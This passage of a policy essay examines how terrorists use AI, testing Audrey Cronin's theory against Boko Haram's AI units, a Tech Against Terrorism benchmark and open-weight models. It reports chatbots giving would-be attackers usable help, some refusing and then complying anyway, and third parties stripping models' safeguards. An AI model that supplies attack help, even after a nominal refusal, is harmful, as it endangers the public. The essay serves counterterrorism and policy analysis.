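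Juelich's account also complicates Cronin's view that technology frees individuals and small groups from needing an army. In Nigeria, a tool that anyone can use made existing armed organisations stronger. Fighters passed questions up to their commanders, the AI units passed answers back down, and outsiders helped with accounts and subscriptions. Such a unit could also reduce what a group loses when its experts die, because the group can put some of its questions to a chatbot. Broekaert and Clarke note that Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed.

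### How long "incremental" will hold

Most specialists expect AI to change terrorism gradually. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, analyses past cases and existing research and expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorists avoid experiments because failure can get them killed or destroy their organisation. Guns and several types of bomb account for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade, which supports the "guns and bombs" view Cronin set out to question. Byman and Subrahmanian think AI will matter most for propaganda, recruitment and support work, and will make beginners somewhat more competent. It cannot give them steady nerves or people they can trust. They cite a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, in which the main suspect had consulted both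 YouTube and ChatGPT, according to reports of the Indian charge sheet. If he could learn much the same from either, the chatbot mainly saved him time.

The charity Tech Against Terrorism tested how much chatbots could help a would-be attacker beyond what a competent person could find by searching the web. For the benchmark, announced in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), its staff put almost 2,500 questions to 27 models, without follow-ups. About a third of the answers gave usable extra help. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they began with a refusal but then supplied the material.

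Two open-weight models in the sample, which third parties had stripped of their safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model got the same number of questions, those two account for at most seven percentage points of the overall rate of one third, and the other 25 would still have given usable help more than a quarter of the time. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it tested only single questions in English, covering 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. That is a reasonable description of how much help a persistent user could get from the models, but the benchmark does not measure whether the user could act on that help.

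Adam Hadley, who runs the charity, doubts that known cases are a good guide to the present, because prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier (Hadley 2026, *Guardrails Under Test*). His organisation has recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI served as an assistant, linked to more than 70 deaths, though the count does not show how many of those people would have survived if AI had not been used.

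The delay matters because the models are improving quickly. The evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. A case that reaches court today may therefore involve a model far weaker than those now on sale.

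Still, the obstacles that Byman and Subrahmanian describe are not software problems. Progress in software should help first with propaganda, fraud and cyberattacks, where the product is digital. Bombings and ambushes also need materials, practice and people who can stay calm under pressure. "Incremental" fairly describes the public record up to early 2026, with Nigeria as a possible exception, but it is less secure as a forecast, and Byman and Subrahmanian themselves call for regular reappraisals. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, reports warnings from people who work on preventing extremism that the most advanced models are already beginning to close the gap between intent and expertise. Broekaert and Clarke think it almost certain that more attackers will consult chatbots, and they class drone swarms and AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks as unlikely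 but foreseeable.

### An open-weight model measured against Cronin's criteria

Hadley agrees with sceptics that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, accessible and easy to adapt. The sceptics often conclude that terrorists will not bother much with advanced AI, but Hadley disagrees because an open-weight model without safeguards, running on private hardware, fits that description almost perfectly. The table compares such a model with every item on Cronin's list. The verdicts are illustrative and are neither Cronin's nor Hadley's.

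| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Yes | Anyone can download the file, and the developer cannot recall it |
| Cheap | Partly | Downloads are usually free, but the largest models need costly computers |
| Simple to use | Mostly | Asking questions is easy, but running a large model privately takes skill |
| Transportable | Yes | A copy can travel over the internet or on a disk |
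| Concealable | Yes, if run privately | The developer never sees the questions |
| Effective | Unclear | The harm depends on the user and on other tools |
| Useful in many settings | Yes | People use the same model to write, translate and program |
| Part of a cluster | Yes | It works with phones, social media and drones |
| Symbolic | Hardly | Nobody can wave a file as fighters wave a rifle |
| Open to unexpected uses | Yes | Users can alter the model as they like |
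| No longer cutting-edge | Barely | The best open-weight models are only months behind |

Open-weight models now lag the best closed models by only months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the lag at about three months in early December, based on general benchmark scores. The research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). The Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov in 1948, eight years before the photograph of a Hungarian insurgent holding one. Governments that count on violent groups being years behind the best technology would have almost no time to prepare.

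When progress is this fast, a model only a few months behind can be much less capable. If METR's trend also held in cybersecurity, a model six or seven months behind would manage tasks less than a third as long as the leading models can. Hadley cites a test by the British and American governments' AI security institutes in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

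The model that is only three months behind is also unlikely to run on a terrorist's laptop. Hadley notes that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too big for home hardware. A group that wants a model that capable must give up some secrecy by renting computers or trusting someone else to host it, while a group that wants privacy at low cost must accept a smaller, weaker model. No single model scores best on every measure in the table. This trade-off may matter less to terrorists than to other users because, as Brian Fishman argues in a passage that Broekaert and Clarke quote, people who do not mind imprecise targeting can make do with less capable models.

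Boko Haram's choices suggest that some of the criteria are preferences rather than requirements. Its AI units paid for subscriptions to commercial chatbots, including some of the most advanced, although the companies could see what they asked and close their accounts. The chatbots' ability and convenience seem to have mattered more to them than concealment. They also did not wait for the technology to age, because the companies were selling their newest models to the public.

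### Does the theory fit software?

Cronin drew up her criteria with physical weapons in mind, and several of them mean little when applied to software. Any computer file is easy to carry and hide, and a free word processor would score nearly as well as the AI model. Her list also offers no way to measure effectiveness, which was obvious for dynamite but is the main point in dispute for AI models. Tech Against Terrorism's comparison with a web search is a better starting point for measuring it.

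A chatbot that gives advice is more like a weapons manual than a weapon. Randall Law's introduction to the roundtable names Ann Larabee's *The Wrong Hands* (2015), a history of such manuals, as the most important predecessor of Cronin's book. Manuals made knowledge public, but their readers still had to learn by doing. Broekaert and Clarke likewise distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can answer questions and suggest what went wrong. How dangerous it is depends largely on how much practice those answers can replace. One of Juelich's interviewees, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), thought they replaced a good deal: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

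Cronin's theory applies more easily when AI steers a machine. A drone that recognises its target combines a physical weapon with software, which is the kind of technology cluster she had in mind. But so far there is less evidence of armed non-state actors using AI in this way than in any other.

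## What Cronin would have governments, armed forces and companies do

Cronin wants democracies to regulate open technologies more than they do, while leaving people free to buy and experiment with them. In her reply to reviewers in Law and colleagues, she calls for a "middle way" between the repressive state power of authoritarian countries and what she sees as American laissez-faire, which leaves people unprotected from dangerous individuals and small groups. She sees the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as one consequence of that neglect. According to Boyd Brown's review, she thinks most Western countries are badly prepared, apart from a few Scandinavian and Baltic states near Russia that have built strong defences for their digital infrastructure.

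### Where each measure would act

Cronin gives her most concrete list of measures in her *Parameters* article. She wants security standards for internet-connected devices, better privacy standards, legal rights over personal data, protection against the wholesale hacking of databases, and more resilience to online psychological operations. These measures are meant to make new technologies harder to use for violence, and none of them would stop anyone from inventing or selling those technologies.

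Security standards are meant to prevent attackers from hijacking devices. In several of Cronin's forecasts, attackers exploit flaws in other people's devices, such as household appliances or cars, to take them over. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for security that buyers cannot see, but if a standard binds all of them, none can gain an advantage by skimping on it. Such a standard does not stop people from buying drones and misusing them, as Islamic State did.

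Privacy and data rights would make it harder for attackers to choose and find a victim. Cronin's argument about open assassination assumed partly that attackers could use stolen personal data, and her book warns that cars now collect gigabytes of information about their drivers and send it to outside companies, many of them with "dubious security protections". A new law could leave thieves less to steal by limiting what companies collect, but it couldn't recall data that has already leaked.

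Resilience to manipulation is meant to weaken mobilisation. Cronin told Jennifer Spindel that some messages start global movements because malicious people and authoritarian governments amplify them, often to sow chaos. Removing networks of fake accounts would help against this amplification, but it would not have helped "Alex", whose Islamic State recruiter relied on personal attention.

Commercial incentives would take effect earliest, while a company is still designing its product. Cronin's history of dynamite showed that a technology is hard to restrain when many people profit from it, so a government has to make protection profitable. She has written less about how to do this than about her other measures. Her clearest example is in her 2023 Fox News column. She notes that draft Chinese rules made AI companies liable for any harm, and says such measures would benefit people in democracies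 too. She does not say there how much a company should owe when a criminal misuses its product to cause harm.

### Protecting infrastructure

On Christmas Day 2020, Anthony Warner broadcast warnings to evacuate, then blew up his camper van outside an AT&T building in Nashville, killing himself. The explosion damaged 41 businesses and disrupted phone and internet service in parts of three states. Six days later, in *The Nashville Bombing and Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, Cronin (2020) suggested that Warner might have been motivated by fear of 5G mobile networks. She argued that, whatever his motive proved to be, the authorities had to prepare for attacks on infrastructure by people who hate technology. She pointed to radical environmental groups that had committed about 600 acts of arson, sabotage and vandalism between 1996 and 2002, and to the Russian channel RT America, which had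 spread false stories about 5G and disease.

The FBI later decided that the bombing was not terrorism, according to Brookings' *Domestic terrorism is evolving. It needs imaginative counterterrorism*. The case is therefore poor evidence of a new wave of anti-technology terrorism, but it shows how much one person can disrupt by damaging a single building. Cronin's broader warning has since gained some support. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, cites two incidents in April 2026 as signs that the old pattern of violence against a technology and its developers may be starting again with AI.

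Cronin's more recent work on infrastructure is mainly about hostile governments. In *AI and National Security*, an article for Carnegie Mellon University, she and Harry Krejsa warn that China has planted malware in American infrastructure so it can sabotage services later. They argue that the electricity grid is a tempting target because AI data centres depend on it. But the data centres need new power supplies, which gives the United States a chance to replace old equipment that was never meant to be online. Cronin made the same case in Carnegie Mellon University's *Power Shift* in July 2025. She and Krejsa favour batteries, advanced reactors and other systems that operators can update as threats change, along with new federal cybersecurity frameworks.

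Software updates let operators repair a flaw quickly, but they could also let an attacker who gains control of a manufacturer's update system reach many sites at once. Better software also does not protect equipment from gunfire. Brookings notes that one person with a legally bought rifle could have carried out the December 2022 attack on the power grid in North Carolina. Spare equipment and backup supplies help against both kinds of attack, whatever the attacker's motive.

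### Advice to the American military

Cronin tells the US military to adapt to commercial innovation because it is too late to bring the most advanced digital research back into government on a large scale. Her historical examples in *Parameters* support this by showing that the side with the best equipment does not always use it best. Germany began the Second World War with more advanced technology than Britain, including radar, but the British built their radar into every part of their air defences.

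American submariners had the opposite problem. Before the war the US Navy trained its commanders to stay hidden and rely on sonar, but they had to come up to periscope depth to find Japanese merchant convoys. Commanders used sonar to direct only 31 of 4,873 known attacks. Many kept to their training and missed their targets, and the navy removed 30% of its submarine commanders in 1942.

Cronin also wants the armed forces to work with tinkerers. Nobel, Marconi and the Wright brothers had no wish to join an army, and she expects many of their successors to feel the same. She thinks the military should appeal to their ideals and take on some of their financial risk. She writes that winning a government contract is now so slow and expensive that most technology start-ups cannot survive the process. She thinks it would be both undesirable and impossible for the United States to force companies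 to serve military aims, as Russia and China do.

Her third proposal is to let people with unusual technical skills move in and out of the armed services without harming their careers. If only career officers and officials run Army Futures Command, which is responsible for modernising the army, they won't know how a start-up works or which commercial products are promising. Deborah Avant, who disagrees with Cronin about much else, also thinks the armed forces may have to rethink their idea of a warrior.

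Cronin denies that a clash of cultures keeps technologists from working with the military, and cites a 2018 survey in which 53% of Americans under 29 had "great confidence" in the military. That is weak evidence, because people can trust an institution without wanting to work for it. That same year, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after its employees protested. Faster contracts would help companies that want to do military work, but they would not have settled that dispute.

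Ukraine provides better evidence for her advice. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, entrepreneurs and officers, concludes that serious preparation for future wars must include options for "radical decentralization" and innovation from below. It also cautions that the Ukrainian case is not conclusive. Ukraine changed its methods under invasion, when the danger of delay was obvious, and a peacetime bureaucracy doesn't face the same pressure.

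### What Ukraine gained from openness

Cronin's 2023 article on Ukraine describes how the country used commercial products together. In the first month of the invasion, according to Ukraine's digital ministry, 260,000 people reported Russian activity through Diia, a government app. Commercial satellites supplied images, small drones watched the front, and software combined the results into a shared map. Analysts at Molfar, a private company, used journalists' photographs and online maps to locate a Russian unit's base in two and a half hours. Ukrainian forces struck it a month later.

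Cronin concluded that the West should help Ukraine innovate faster instead of expecting conscripts to master Western tactics quickly. She also advised the United States and its allies to start teaching their own citizens, long before a war, digital skills and how to resist psychological manipulation. Such teaching would serve a military purpose as well as protect citizens.

Cronin had warned in 2020 about some of the tools she later praised, such as facial recognition. Ukrainian soldiers used Clearview AI's software, which can search two billion images from a Russian social network, to identify people on the battlefield. They also found Russian troops through data from phone calls and social media posts. Strict privacy rules might have prevented Clearview from collecting those images. Cronin does not explain in either article how a law could prevent dangerous uses of these tools while allowing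 helpful ones, though she warns that criminals and authoritarian regimes will copy Ukraine's methods.

Openness was only part of Ukraine's advantage. It also had a government that could organise volunteers, allies who sent billions of dollars' worth of weapons, and technology workers with years of experience as subcontractors to large foreign companies. A terrorist cell can buy the same drone but has none of this support. Counting good and bad users therefore understates the case for keeping such tools on sale, because a threatened democracy can often do far more with them than a small group can.

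The war also made Ukraine dependent on companies. SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites connected Ukrainian units, tried to limit their use in offensive operations, although Cronin reports that this caused only minor disruption. Companies that can deny their services to terrorists can also deny them to a government's allies. Cronin wrote in 2020 that technology companies were richer and more powerful than many states, and her Carnegie Mellon biography lists a 2023 paper on the subject, *How Private Tech Companies Are Reshaping Great Power Competition*. The Carnegie Endowment likewise argues that such companies' influence has major consequences for how states use power. Cronin prefers persuading companies to coercing them, which leaves open what a government should do when a company refuses.

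### Avant's objections

Avant's first objection to Cronin's policies is that the features that make a technology dangerous also make it useful. Low cost, ease of use and portability help climate activists organise and helped programmers build apps to contain COVID-19. She agrees with Cronin that regulation need not stifle technology, but says this leaves open how to regulate, especially since Cronin admits that policymakers lack technical knowledge. Clumsy rules could push well-meaning people into breaking the law.

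Cronin does not answer Avant's objection directly in the roundtable, beyond calling for a middle way. Her specific measures are a better reply. A rule against insecure devices or careless handling of data leaves a product cheap and easy to use, so it takes away little of what Avant values. Avant's objection applies much more to rules that delay or prevent a product's release.

Avant's complaint that Cronin overlooks the harm states do also bears on these policies. Political leaders spread falsehoods through social media, and the United States has used drones for targeted killings that many observers say violate humanitarian law. Cronin says her book does cover such abuses, including China's digital repression, the use of a Gatling gun against American steel strikers in 1892 and the Palmer Raids on immigrants in 1919.

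These examples show that Cronin does not consider states benevolent, but not how her policies would restrain them. A government that fights online manipulation has to decide which messages count as manipulation, and may be tempted to include those of its critics. Data rights protect citizens from the state only if they bind the police and intelligence agencies as well as companies. Cronin's middle way needs courts and legislatures that can enforce such limits, and Avant doubts that democracies can take their own health for granted.

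Avant argues that other bodies besides states govern technology. The Global Network Initiative brings together companies, academics and civil society groups to limit repression and violence online, and Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto exposes the use of technology against people's rights. She writes that narrow interests can capture a state, and that public action tends to work better when businesses and civil society commit themselves too.

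Cronin replies that she was not writing about internet governance and that many of the devices in her book, such as quadcopters, do not need the internet. She denies treating states as the only bodies that govern and names several other organisations, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Her point about quadcopters is correct, but Avant's argument is stronger for AI, where a few companies decide which models to release and whether anyone may download them.

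### American and Chinese rules for AI

In her Fox News column, Cronin observed that China regulated commercial AI closely but placed no visible limits on its army's use of AI, while the United States did the reverse. China's draft rules of April 2023 banned discrimination by AI and required security assessments before release. They also required content to follow "socialist core values". Cronin wanted democracies to adopt similar protections without the censorship, applying her middle way to AI.

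Cronin praised the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons for keeping them under human control, though it requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not ban weapons that choose targets by themselves. She argued that such limits made American forces safer without holding them back, since the real obstacles to military AI were bureaucratic and cultural.

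Cronin also responded to the fear that regulation would let China pull ahead by pointing out that China's own rules were strict. She thought those rules were slowing Chinese companies, and described Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, as years behind ChatGPT. Since then, the best Chinese models have come within months of the best American ones. This supports her view that a country can regulate AI and still make rapid progress, but contradicts her judgement that China was falling behind. American regulators can no longer count on a lead of several years to give them time.

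### Which measures work on an open-weight model

An article in War on the Rocks argues that many of the risks from violent non-state groups using AI will come from freely available open-source and open-weight models. Cronin has not explained how her measures would apply to such models. The assessment below is illustrative and not hers.

| Measure | Before release | After people have downloaded the model |
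|---|---|---|
| Security assessment | The developer can change, delay or withhold the model | The results can guide only warnings and later versions |
| Liability for harm | The developer has a reason to test and to be cautious | The developer cannot repair the copies, and victims may struggle to prove which model an attacker used |
| Security standards for devices | No effect on the model | Still work, because an attacker needs a flaw to exploit |
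| Privacy and data rights | Can keep some personal data out of training | Still protect data that has not leaked |
| Resilience to manipulation | Little effect | Still works, through social media companies and a better-informed public |
| Stronger infrastructure | No effect on the model | Still works, whatever tool the attacker uses |

Most of Cronin's original measures still work once a model can be downloaded, because they protect the target and do not depend on controlling the tool. But they will need to work faster. A model that helps attackers find software flaws gives manufacturers less time to fix them, so standards must require devices to be secure when sold and to receive prompt updates for as long as people use them. Defenders can download the same model and look for the flaws themselves.

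Social media companies can still remove fake accounts, even when they cannot tell which model wrote the messages. They cannot intervene in a private conversation between a recruit and a chatbot running on someone's own computer. Controls on explosives would also still work, because a model can give advice but cannot supply materials.

Security assessments and liability, the two measures Cronin took from the Chinese rules, have most of their effect before a model is released. An assessment would have to assume that users will remove the model's safeguards, as third parties have already done with some models. Testing whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests would therefore reveal little. The developer would need to test what the model can do once it no longer refuses, and withhold the weights if it is too dangerous. After release, a government could still put pressure on companies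 that rent out computers or host the largest models, but it could not use this pressure to control models small enough to run on home hardware.

Such rules burden everyone who would have used the model well, as Avant's first objection predicts. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, finds only limited evidence so far that generative AI greatly improves what terrorists can do. That favours withholding only models that prove seriously dangerous in testing. But regulators cannot wait for proof from actual attacks, because by then nobody will be able to recall the copies.

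An American law would also not cover many of the most important models, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. China's rules provide for security assessments, but Cronin wrote that the government's top priority was political alignment with the Communist Party. A model could satisfy Chinese censors and still help someone plan an attack abroad. The United States could forbid American companies to host it, but a group with its own copy and enough computing power could keep using it.
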